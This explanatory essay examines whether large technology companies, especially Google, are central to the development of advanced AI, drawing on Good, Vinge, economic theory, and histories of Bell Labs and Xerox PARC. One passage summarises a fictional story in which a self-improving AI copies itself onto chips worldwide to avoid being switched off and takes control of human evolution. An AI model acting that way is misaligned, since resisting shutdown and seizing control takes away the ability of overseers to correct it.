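# Large technology companies' influence over the path to advanced AI

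## What does it mean for a company to influence the path to advanced AI?

Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power, money and sales channels behind today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since the 2000s, before most of these systems existed, commentators have argued that a dominant technology company would be central to advanced AI whichever of two paths AI development took (the centrality claim). On one path, computers extend what people can do until people and machines together outperform any unaided human mind. On the other, a small group builds a system that improves itself. The claim is usually about Google, and Phil Goetz even declared in the LessWrong post *I know when the singularity will occur* that Google had already won the race.

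Who builds advanced AI matters partly because builders make choices that others have to live with. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Amodei has a stake in that view, since it justifies building AI carefully rather than not building it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees that careless builders could make the risks much worse, but doubts that Anthropic's standards are close to good enough.

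The other reason is that advanced AI could concentrate power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns of an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to reverse, and recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries before it can happen. In ECPS's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson counts AI companies themselves among the possible culprits, because such systems would give them extraordinary power. The form of the technology also affects who holds power. When millions of people use AI as a tool, many decisions stay with them, even if one company sets the terms of use. If the AI is instead a self-improving system inside a single organisation, whoever runs that organisation makes those decisions.

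### The path through self-improving machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the second path its classic argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later authors usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
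2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this condition in full. Good had raised the same worry in a 1959 lecture at IBM. In the passage that Stafforini reproduces, he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

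Step three relies on reasoning that the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out. Suppose people design the first machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can design something better than the best machine people could design. Since people were able to design this machine, it can design something better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) then splits the argument into three premises: within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person; within decades of that, AI more intelligent than any person; and within further decades, AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

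Chalmers also distinguishes a rise in intelligence from a rise in speed. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers are programs running on the new hardware, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to four years, so in theory speed could double any number of times within that period. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

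According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. The prediction was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which Chalmers makes explicit and critics can reject. It also holds only in the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters, which are disasters, lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention that stop a system from using an ability it has. Chalmers notes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could be treated either as an obstacle to using an ability or as a sign that the system never had it.

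Companies become relevant to the argument at that footnote. Good wrote about what a machine could design but left open what it would need to build and test the design. According to *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025), a common scenario a decade or two ago was that a small team would build a program that went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, may involve more than software. Davidson distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. A system that only rewrites its own training code could use the first loop on machines its owner already has. The other two depend on the companies that design and manufacture chips.

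### The path through stronger human abilities

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought people paid too much attention to machines working alone. Writing for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and surpass people. Large computer networks and their users might wake up together as a single intelligent entity. The connection between person and computer might grow so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

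Vinge grouped work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, the most ambitious form of what engineers call augmentation, the use of computers to extend what people can do. He thought it "very likely" that this was a much easier road than pure AI. People already have working minds, so the hardest development problems are solved, and adding to a mind ought to be easier than working out what one is and building it from nothing. The work was also going ahead without anyone planning it. Every improvement in finding or sharing information counted as a gain over natural intelligence, and businesses already had reason to pay for such improvements. Vinge's suggested projects included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, interfaces that didn't tie users to a desk, and software that made a group more effective than its members. He thought the Internet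 was moving fastest of everything on his list and might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did.

The weak point is the comparison with AI. Vinge assumed that builders would first have to work out what human minds are. Developers of today's language models skipped that step. They train a program on enormous quantities of human writing, and the program learns the patterns in it. The path to AI turned out to be shorter than he expected, although it also starts from what people had already worked out and written down.

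Vinge treated AI and intelligence amplification as connected, writing that work in one will often have applications in the other. A coding assistant is a good modern example because it augments a programmer. When that programmer works at an AI company and the assistant does a growing share of the work on its own successor, the assistant also becomes part of the kind of loop Good described. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz says that closing this loop is Anthropic's core business plan.

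Vinge (1993) had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but he did not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge warned that group software, used in politics, would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) still thought sudden amplification dangerous because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but he allowed that it might come gradually. By then he had dropped biology from his list of routes and added a world of networked sensors and processors embedded in everyday objects. The network route still has advocates. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) observe that effective human groups rely on division of labour and structured disagreement, and they want designers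 to build both into AI.

### Models, compute and the companies behind them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever led to success.

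All of this uses compute, the processing power for training, running and experimenting on models. In its decision on *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained that the models are too big and the training data too plentiful for ordinary computer processors, so developers need large numbers of specialised accelerator chips, networked to work on one calculation in parallel. Experiments add to the compute developers need, because researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without training a model with it.

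More compute does not necessarily produce a better model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures in December 2026 that illustrate this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining than OpenAI's o3, with an error score of 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better), but o3 scored 149 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. Kaplan attributes gaps like this to large-scale reinforcement learning. He also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. How much a company gains from having the most chips therefore depends on what its researchers know how to do with them.

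Three kinds of company are involved. A hyperscaler, such as Microsoft with its Azure cloud service, runs very large data centres and rents out their capacity. A chipmaker designs or manufactures the accelerators, and Nvidia is the best-known example. A frontier lab trains frontier models. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, rents most of its compute. It had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Some companies belong to more than one kind. Google designs accelerators, runs data centres, trains frontier models and puts them into its own consumer products, an arrangement economists call vertical integration.

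### Five forms of influence

A company can affect the development of AI without training a model. It helps to distinguish five forms of influence, because a company may be strong in one and weak in another.

- Supplying inputs means providing what developers cannot work without, above all chips and compute. Google supplies computing power to Discovery Loop, a startup that plans to use an automated research system to improve its own AI designs, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).
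- Owning or financing labs means holding shares in them or paying for their growth. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which made it the largest investor there, as the CMA found.
- Controlling distribution means standing between a model and its users. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).
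- Setting the research agenda means deciding which problems researchers work on and which systems they build. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model and moved dozens of engineers from extending capabilities to safety, compliance and monitoring, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).
- Shaping rules means influencing the laws and standards that bind everyone in the industry. Amodei used the essay that announced the postponement to propose five principles for US federal law, among them outside testing that would let a regulator block a dangerous release.

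These forms of influence can reinforce one another. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, sell its models to customers and compete with it. Reuters calculated that the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through them. They also see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute. Distributing a developer's models can therefore add to the power a company has as its compute supplier.

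### Influence, control and being first

Influence is weaker than control. UK merger law distinguishes three levels: material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, de facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control comes with formal ownership. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. The board of OpenAI's parent non-profit gave Microsoft no notice before it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and the CMA investigated because Microsoft might have played a part in his return.

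The regulator found no clear line between influence and control, but its reasons suggest how a company might move from one to the other. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. A company's reliance on its suppliers can therefore matter as well as who holds the votes. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. But Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, so the founders can outvote any investor and still have to plan around what their suppliers can deliver. Suppliers can depend on their customers too, since one that builds data centres for a single enormous customer needs that customer to keep paying.

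Being central is also different from being first. A company is central if the course or timing of advanced AI would change substantially without it, and first if its own system reaches some level of capability before anyone else's. A chipmaker that supplies every contender can be central without being first. If Discovery Loop built the first system that improves itself, Google would have been central to the result even with no Google model involved. In the older picture, where advanced AI comes from a program in a basement, the program's developer is first and no large company is central.

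A supplier's influence over a lab depends largely on how easily the lab can replace it. Anthropic offers its models on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI once had to get all its compute from Microsoft, but it won enough freedom to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that began with a planned $100 billion. A lab that can move between suppliers may need hyperscalers as a group without needing any particular one. The centrality claim is usually about one company, so evidence that labs depend on the group does not establish it.

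## What did earlier writers say about large corporations and new technology?

The belief that important technology needs a very large company is older than the computer industry. Economists argued about it for much of the twentieth century, using cars, chemicals and telephones as examples. They also asked which part of the work needs a large company, a question that people who consider such companies central to advanced AI tend to skip. Inventing something, developing it until it works at scale and choosing which version to build are separate jobs, and different people may do them.

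### Schumpeter's case for the large firm

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who taught at Harvard, published *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* in 1942, when large companies were deeply unpopular in the United States. Economists of the time judged markets against perfect competition, an ideal in which many small firms sell the same goods and none can affect the price. By that standard, a dominant company does harm because it restricts output and charges more. In chapters reproduced as *Creative Destruction* (Schumpeter, 1950), he replied that economists were judging an industry at a single moment, while capitalism is a process of constant replacement. He argued that the competition that matters comes from new products, technologies and kinds of organisation, which threaten existing firms' survival and not just their profit margins.

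Schumpeter thought large firms had advantages in that process. They could often put better people in charge, had stronger finances, and could protect an investment until it had paid for itself. He likened long-range investment during rapid technical change to shooting at a target that moves jerkily, and thought few firms would try it without patents, secrecy, long contracts or some power to hold prices up. If every rival could enter a new field at once, no firm could afford to open it. Just as brakes let cars travel faster, restrictions that look harmful in any one year could therefore speed up growth over decades.

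Schumpeter's evidence was the standard of living. Since 1899, the hours of work needed to buy the goods in a worker's budget had fallen, seemingly faster than before. In an extract reprinted in McCraw's *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2008), he wrote that the trail of the most conspicuous progress led "to the doors of the large concerns". This shows that big business and rapid progress went together, but either could have caused the other, since firms also grow large in industries where the technology is already improving quickly.

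Schumpeter called the large firm the most powerful engine of economic progress, but people who cite him often leave out his qualifications. He thought size was neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, and that a cartel that improved nothing did the damage textbooks predicted. Even the three carmakers that by then had over 80% of American sales would, he argued, attract new competitors if they let quality slip. McCraw warns against reading Schumpeter as simply preferring big firms to small ones, because his other books repeatedly describe "New Men" founding "New Firms". Schumpeter's argument gives some reason to expect large companies to be important in advanced AI, but much less reason to expect today's dominant company to be the important one, since it could be destroyed by the same process that made it dominant.

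### Galbraith's planning system

A generation later John Kenneth Galbraith, another Harvard economist, went further and argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that the largest companies controlled the American economy, which was no longer a free-enterprise system in any useful sense. His best-known example of the cost of modern production was the Ford Mustang, which took three and a half years to prepare and required $9 million of engineering and styling and $50 million of tooling before Ford sold any. Galbraith reasoned that a company committing so much money so far ahead cannot wait to see what the market wants. It has to secure its supplies, capital and customers in advance, which he called planning. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he attributed the shape of economic society to "the imperatives of technology and organization, not the images of ideology".

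No single executive knows enough to do such planning. Galbraith thought that real power had passed from owners to what he called the technostructure, the engineers, planners, marketers and managers whose combined knowledge goes into each decision. These people want the company to survive and grow, and they have little reason to seek higher earnings once it earns enough to keep shareholders quiet.

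Galbraith argued that large firms also plan what their customers will want. In the usual account, which he called the accepted sequence, people want things and firms try to supply them. The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* describes his revised sequence, in which large firms start with what their technology makes possible, decide what they would like to produce, and then use advertising to create the demand. Galbraith thought planning had mostly freed large firms from the new competitors that Schumpeter believed kept them alert.

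According to *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State* (Skidelsky, 1996), critics said Galbraith had exaggerated the power and efficiency of the largest companies and played down the independence of consumers and governments. They also said he had assumed a steady trend towards business concentration when there was none, and had never explained how the plans of separate companies add up to a planning system. Ford's history also weakens his argument, because only a few years before the Mustang the company lost some $250 million on the Edsel, a car it had researched and advertised heavily. Galbraith's point about commitment holds up better than his point about demand. Anthropic's long-term compute purchases are planning in his sense, and they bind the company whether or not demand meets expectations.

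### What an incumbent gains from an invention

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an inventor who serves a competitive industry. Suppose, to use figures that are not Arrow's, that a monopolist earns 100 a year and an invention would raise that to 120. The monopolist gains only 20, because the new profit mostly replaces profit it already had. A newcomer who takes the whole market with the same invention gains 120.

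The result also holds for inventions too small to displace the old method. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of each unit by 10. A competitive industry that sells 40 units would pay the inventor royalties of up to 400. A monopolist sells fewer units to keep its price up. If it would sell 25 with the new method, the invention is worth at most 250 to it. Arrow acknowledged one counterargument, that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention to itself.

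Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by adding a rival. Suppose again that the incumbent would earn 120 if it owned the invention. If a newcomer patents it first, the two firms share the market, and competition leaves the incumbent with 40 and the newcomer with 60. The patent is then worth 60 to the newcomer but 80 to the incumbent, the difference between 120 and 40. The incumbent wins the bidding whenever a monopoly would earn more than the two competitors combined. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* summarises the thesis as saying that the incumbent may outspend rivals who are better at research. The incumbent need not even use what it has patented. Buying the rival company would also preserve the monopoly, which is one reason regulators watch purchases of AI startups.

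The two results differ because they assume different things about what happens if the incumbent does nothing. Arrow stated that in his monopoly case only the monopolist can invent, so the alternative is that the old product carries on. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that somebody else will get the invention. The same incumbent would therefore pay very different amounts:

| If the incumbent does not get the invention | Most the incumbent would pay | Most a newcomer would pay |
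|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it and the incumbent still earns 100 | 20 | No newcomer |
| A newcomer gets it and the two share the market | 80 | 60 |
| A newcomer gets it and takes the whole market | 120 | 120 |

The last row covers inventions that make the old product worthless. Such an invention is worth as much to a newcomer as to the incumbent, so the theory gives no reason to expect the incumbent to win. This case is the closest in the table to what people expect of a self-improving AI system.

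Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that spending more reliably brings the invention sooner. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such deterministic models a tiny lead is enough to keep everyone else out. If nobody knows when success will come, the result can reverse again, because the incumbent keeps earning its 100 until somebody succeeds and so has less reason to hurry. The kind of invention also matters. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the invention is a better product to sell beside the old one, since one owner can set both prices so that the products do not undercut each other. Theory alone therefore does not show whether a dominant company will push a new technology forward or delay it, because that depends on how much of its present business the technology would replace and how seriously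 it takes its rivals.

### Where twentieth-century inventions came from

John Jewkes, an Oxford economist, and his colleagues David Sawers and Richard Stillerman traced who had done the early work on about sixty important inventions of the twentieth century (sixty-one, according to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*). In FEE's *The Sources of Invention* (1958), Jewkes reported that more than half came from individuals, meaning people who worked for themselves or in places such as universities that left them free to follow their own ideas.

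Jewkes's clearest conclusion was that no simple generalisation explains where inventions come from. Inventors outside the aircraft-engine industry developed the jet engine in Britain and Germany at almost the same time, and two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film. Large companies also produced important inventions, including nylon at du Pont and the transistor at Bell. A few inventions, such as polyethylene at Imperial Chemical Industries, were partly accidents.

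The count has limits. Jewkes and his co-authors chose the list themselves, and it gives the zip fastener the same weight as the transistor. It also leaves out atomic energy and space satellites, the projects that had done most to persuade people that research now needed huge teams. Most importantly, they separated invention from development and studied only invention. In many of their cases, the invention ended up with a large company. Individual inventors developed the mechanical cotton picker far enough that large firms bought or licensed their patents, and a wealthy engineer who found a way to crack petroleum sold his ideas to the oil companies.

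Patent records support the same conclusion. Hintz, in *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*, finds that individuals received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of the total through the 1950s. But inventors who held patents in their own names could still work with companies. Hintz's main example, Samuel Ruben, preferred to license his patents, chiefly to the P.R. Mallory Company. *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* followed highly productive inventors of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found them increasingly likely to form long-term ties with a firm. In the north-eastern United States they seem to have done so by taking jobs in large companies, while in the Midwest they more often became principals in firms that carried their own names.

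### The Bell System

The American telephone monopoly is a good test of what a dominant company does to other people's inventions. AT&T's Bell System ran most of the country's telephone lines, made the equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric and did its research at Bell Laboratories. It strongly supports Schumpeter's argument that monopoly profits can fund innovation. With a secure income and a commitment to basic science, Bell Labs produced the transistor, the solar cell and the laser.

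In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against a breakup, and the case ended in January 1956 with a milder settlement known as a consent decree. Bell had to license its existing patents for free to nearly anyone who asked, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

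In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) used citations from other companies as a sign of follow-on invention, because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups were cited at nearly the same rate until 1954. The Bell patents were then cited more often until around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

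Over the first five years, the decree raised follow-on citations by 17%, or around 1,000 in total. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another paper on the decree, puts the rise in citations at 7%. Both papers trace the increase to young and small firms.

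None of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the government had set out to open. The journal version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) confirms that pattern. The reason seems to be that Bell still controlled the customers. Its operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so free access to the technology did little for rival manufacturers. Outside telecommunications, Bell sold nothing and could not block other companies.

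In 1984 the government broke up Bell, separating the local telephone companies from the rest of the company. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared telecommunications patents with patents in similar technologies where Bell had not been active. They estimate that the breakup raised patenting by 19%, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, but its number of important patents did not fall. Patents are a rough measure of invention, since many are worth little, but the industry's research spending also rose.

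The two episodes make it hard to judge a dominant company's overall effect by its output. Bell invented a great deal while keeping other people from inventing. Its control was strongest over distribution, and giving away its patents did not weaken that control.

### Choosing between designs

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied how American industry automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. He took up the question of whether an industry picked the better of two designs, which citation counts cannot answer because little later work builds on the rejected design.

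After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies. General Electric and other firms had built working versions by the late 1940s. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the path of the cutting tool from a drawing and coded it as numbers on a punched tape. The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan contractor who made helicopter rotor blades. The US Air Force paid for its development, much of it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later bought about a hundred of the machines for its suppliers.

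Noble argued that numerical control was adopted over record-playback because it suited the people paying for it. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts and cared little about cost. Managers liked a system that moved decisions from the machinist to the office. Record-playback would have been cheaper for many ordinary workshops, but it left control with the machinist, and few companies pursued it.

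The obvious objection to Noble's argument is that numerical control could do more than record-playback. A programmer can describe a curved surface that no machinist could cut by hand, while record-playback can only repeat what a machinist has done. That explains why the Air Force wanted numerical control, but not why it spread to shops that made simple parts. Nobody knows how good record-playback would have become with similar funding, so Noble's case shows that a workable alternative existed, but not that it was better. In his account, a government customer had the decisive influence, and large manufacturers came second.

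### Xerox PARC

A company can also fund a new direction in technology and then miss most of the profit from it. Xerox, which had grown rich on photocopiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. By 1973 PARC had built the Alto, a personal computer whose screen could show images as well as text. The Alto used a mouse, which Douglas Engelbart's group had invented in the 1960s. PARC also produced the laser printer and Ethernet, which is still the standard way to connect computers in an office.

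Xerox did not sell the Alto as a commercial product. Its successor, the Star, came out in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation, the same year IBM launched a personal computer at about a tenth of the price. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979 under a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares, and Apple brought a similar screen design to a wide market with the Macintosh in 1984. Robert Metcalfe left Xerox to sell Ethernet equipment through his own company, 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to found Adobe.

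The laser printer was the exception. It became a business worth billions of dollars and probably repaid the cost of the whole laboratory. It was also the invention closest to Xerox's existing products, since a laser printer is largely a copier that takes its image from a computer.

Eight years before Xerox opened PARC, Arrow described why companies have difficulty controlling the results of their research. Research produces information, and using that information in a product reveals at least part of it. Employees also take it with them when they change jobs. Xerox was arguably central to personal computing, but it gained little control over how others used its research.

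### Who invents, who develops and who chooses

Schumpeter and Galbraith expected invention to move into the laboratories of large companies, but Jewkes thought the facts contradicted them. Arrow saw that a large corporation can insure itself against failed research, because it runs many projects and can survive the failure of most of them. He still thought individual talent probably mattered much more than the firm as an organisation, and that a wider range of people could receive research contracts if they could rent the equipment they needed. AI developers can now rent computing equipment through the cloud, which helps small groups to invent but makes them dependent on the company that owns the equipment.

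Earlier writers disagree less about development at scale. Jewkes's independent inventors often ended up selling to large firms, and development costs kept rising after the period he studied. Charles Hitch, in a comment published with Arrow's paper, put the cost of developing a new military aircraft or missile at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, more than any aircraft company could risk alone. Young companies, however, made the most use of the patents freed by the Bell decree, which they could do in industries where no dominant firm controlled access to customers.

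The writers disagree most about who chooses among designs. Schumpeter thought competition decided, with new products driving out old ones. Galbraith thought the technostructure chose, and Noble thought managers and the military did. Hitch noticed that cost can change how people choose. Before the war, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army Air Corps flew them against one another. Once prototypes became too expensive, the Air Force picked a winner from drawings and estimates, and the other designs usually went no further. The number of organisations able to pay also affects how many designs get tried. After the Bell breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer found patents in about 9% more of the narrow subfields of telecommunications than they would have expected without it, which suggests that the industry had left some approaches unexplored while one company controlled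 the network.

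## Why did commentators expect Google to be central?

In 2000, Google was two years old and had about a quarter of the search market and, by co-founder Larry Page's account, $80 million a year in advertising revenue (Fortune, 2025). Page and co-founder Sergey Brin were already describing search as a route to artificial intelligence. Over the next decade, other people predicted that Google would get there, mostly on the basis of what it owned.

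Google owned so much because of how its search engine worked. It ranked each web page by the links that led to it, and finding those links required reading every page they might come from. MacKenzie (2025) explains in *The Future of Search* that this led the founders to copy and index practically the whole Web. They couldn't afford powerful computers, so they bought thousands of cheap ones, which kept breaking down. Google's engineers eventually wrote software that treated a warehouse of machines as one computer and worked around any that failed. Once Google could do this for web pages, it could also do it for books, maps and email.

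### Search as a form of AI

"Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Page said in an October 2000 interview included in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted. Since almost everything was on the Web, he argued, such an engine could answer basically any question, which would obviously make it intelligent. He said Google was "nowhere near" this but could get closer step by step.

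Page and Brin repeatedly described the ideal search engine as a form of intelligence. In May 2002, Page told a Stanford audience that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete" (*Google Speaks*), a term computer scientists use for problems that can't be solved without solving AI as a whole. In an interview that year, Brin said a perfect search engine "would be the mind of God" (Willison 2002, *The mind of God*). At a Google conference in 2006, Page again called the ultimate search engine artificial intelligence (Battelle 2006, *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…*), and he put search at only about 5% of the way there (*Inside the Google mind*).

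In February 2007 Page gave scientists at the American Association for the Advancement of Science a reason to think AI was within reach. He said that human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, which is less than a modern operating system. He concluded that the brain's algorithms probably aren't very complicated and that AI would need "a lot of computation" more than clever algorithms (dmodha, 2007, *Google and AI*). He added that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale, according to the longer transcript in *Google Founder* (2007).

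The argument from DNA has a gap, because a short program can still be very hard to find. But it explains why Page thought a search company had a good chance. If computation was the bottleneck, the company best at running huge numbers of machines would have an advantage over the one with the best theory of the mind.

### Books for an AI to read

The most quoted evidence comes from George Dyson, a historian of technology who visited Google in October 2005 at the invitation of some of its engineers. Google had begun scanning library books. In Dyson (2005), *Turing's Cathedral*, one of his hosts tells him that the company isn't scanning the books for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI."

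Dyson also argued that search engines were making computers work more like living cells. A conventional computer can use a piece of information only if the program gives its exact address in memory, while a cell's instructions amount to "do this with the next copy of that which comes along". Search engines are closer to the cell's method because they find things by content. Programs as well as people can use the map of the digital world that this creates, and Dyson expected programs to start acting on what they found. He called Google "Turing's cathedral, awaiting its soul", but admitted that his picture of how a true AI would show itself was an untestable hypothesis. The remark about the books came from one unnamed engineer, who may have been joking, and it doesn't show what Google's managers had planned.

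The journalist John Battelle had reached a similar view in his book *The Search*. Earlier researchers had tried to give computers common sense by writing hundreds of thousands of rules by hand, and it hadn't worked. In a manuscript passage that he reprints in *How Search Drove Generative AI*, Battelle predicted that search was more likely to become intelligent by using the intelligence already on the Web, in people's links, words and behaviour. He thought Google had come closest.

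In 2006 the magazine Business 2.0 published Taylor's *Google Is God*, which turns these ideas into a fictional account of Google's future, told from the year 2105. By 2020 the company has digitised every book, film and song. Later it tries to predict what customers will want before they know it themselves. This is too hard for human brains, so its programmers write StrongBot, the first self-improving AI. In January 2072 StrongBot becomes self-aware. It copies itself onto chips around the planet to avoid being switched off, takes control of human evolution, and ends up storing, upgrading and networking human consciousness. The story is playful, but Taylor based it on interviews with Dyson, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and two researchers who worried about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro. Taylor reports that Kurzweil suggested self-improving AI would come from data mining like Google's,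 not from a robotics laboratory.

### Doubts in 2007

People who looked at what Google's researchers were doing were less impressed. Ben Goertzel ran Novamente, a small company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. He gave a talk at Google in 2007 and asked around. He concludes in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) that the company was not seriously trying to build AGI.

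Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had introduced the talk with a joke. In his telling, Page had asked him whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig had entered human-level intelligence in the project planner for 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

Goertzel thought AGI required a deep understanding of cognition, while Google hired for coding skill and relied on masses of data. He admitted that the company could start an AGI project at any time with a trivial share of its resources. But he predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it". As a competitor, he had reason to believe that money and data weren't enough.

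That September, Norvig gave his own view at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which drew about 600 people, according to Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007). "The Singularity is a period, not a point," Norvig said, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), an audience member's account. He had searched the academic literature for AI papers with the phrase "unlike previous" and found that the rate of claimed breakthroughs had changed little since 1968. He took this as a sign that no major discovery was close. The test is weak, because researchers nearly always present their work as new, whether or not a real breakthrough is coming.

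Farber (2007) reports in *Google co-evolving with the Web* that Norvig also listed what an AGI would need. The list included a way to combine logic with probability, and the ability to build complex patterns from simple ones, such as from pixels to lines to faces. The system would have to learn all this efficiently from large amounts of data and keep updating. The audience member who wrote up the talk concluded that Google would keep improving its products gradually and leave AGI to others. Norvig's other statements that year fit this conclusion. He said in an interview excerpted by KDnuggets (2007) that the core of Google's research was "still search and advertising".

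### Goetz's list of advantages

Phil Goetz made the boldest version of the forecast on 6 September 2013, when he posted *I know when the singularity will occur* on LessWrong, a forum whose members had long discussed the risks of AI. He gave these reasons for thinking that the race to build a self-improving AI was already over:

1. Google had the world's greatest computing capacity and the most expertise in spreading a task over many machines. By Goetz's account it had installed its millionth server in July 2008.
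2. It had the best collection of people who were interested in AI and able to work on it, along with two of the four smartest executives in Silicon Valley. A footnote gave the other two as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.
3. It held the largest stores of online data and personal data.
4. It had the largest library of scanned books, including textbooks, and could add academic journals by subscribing to them.
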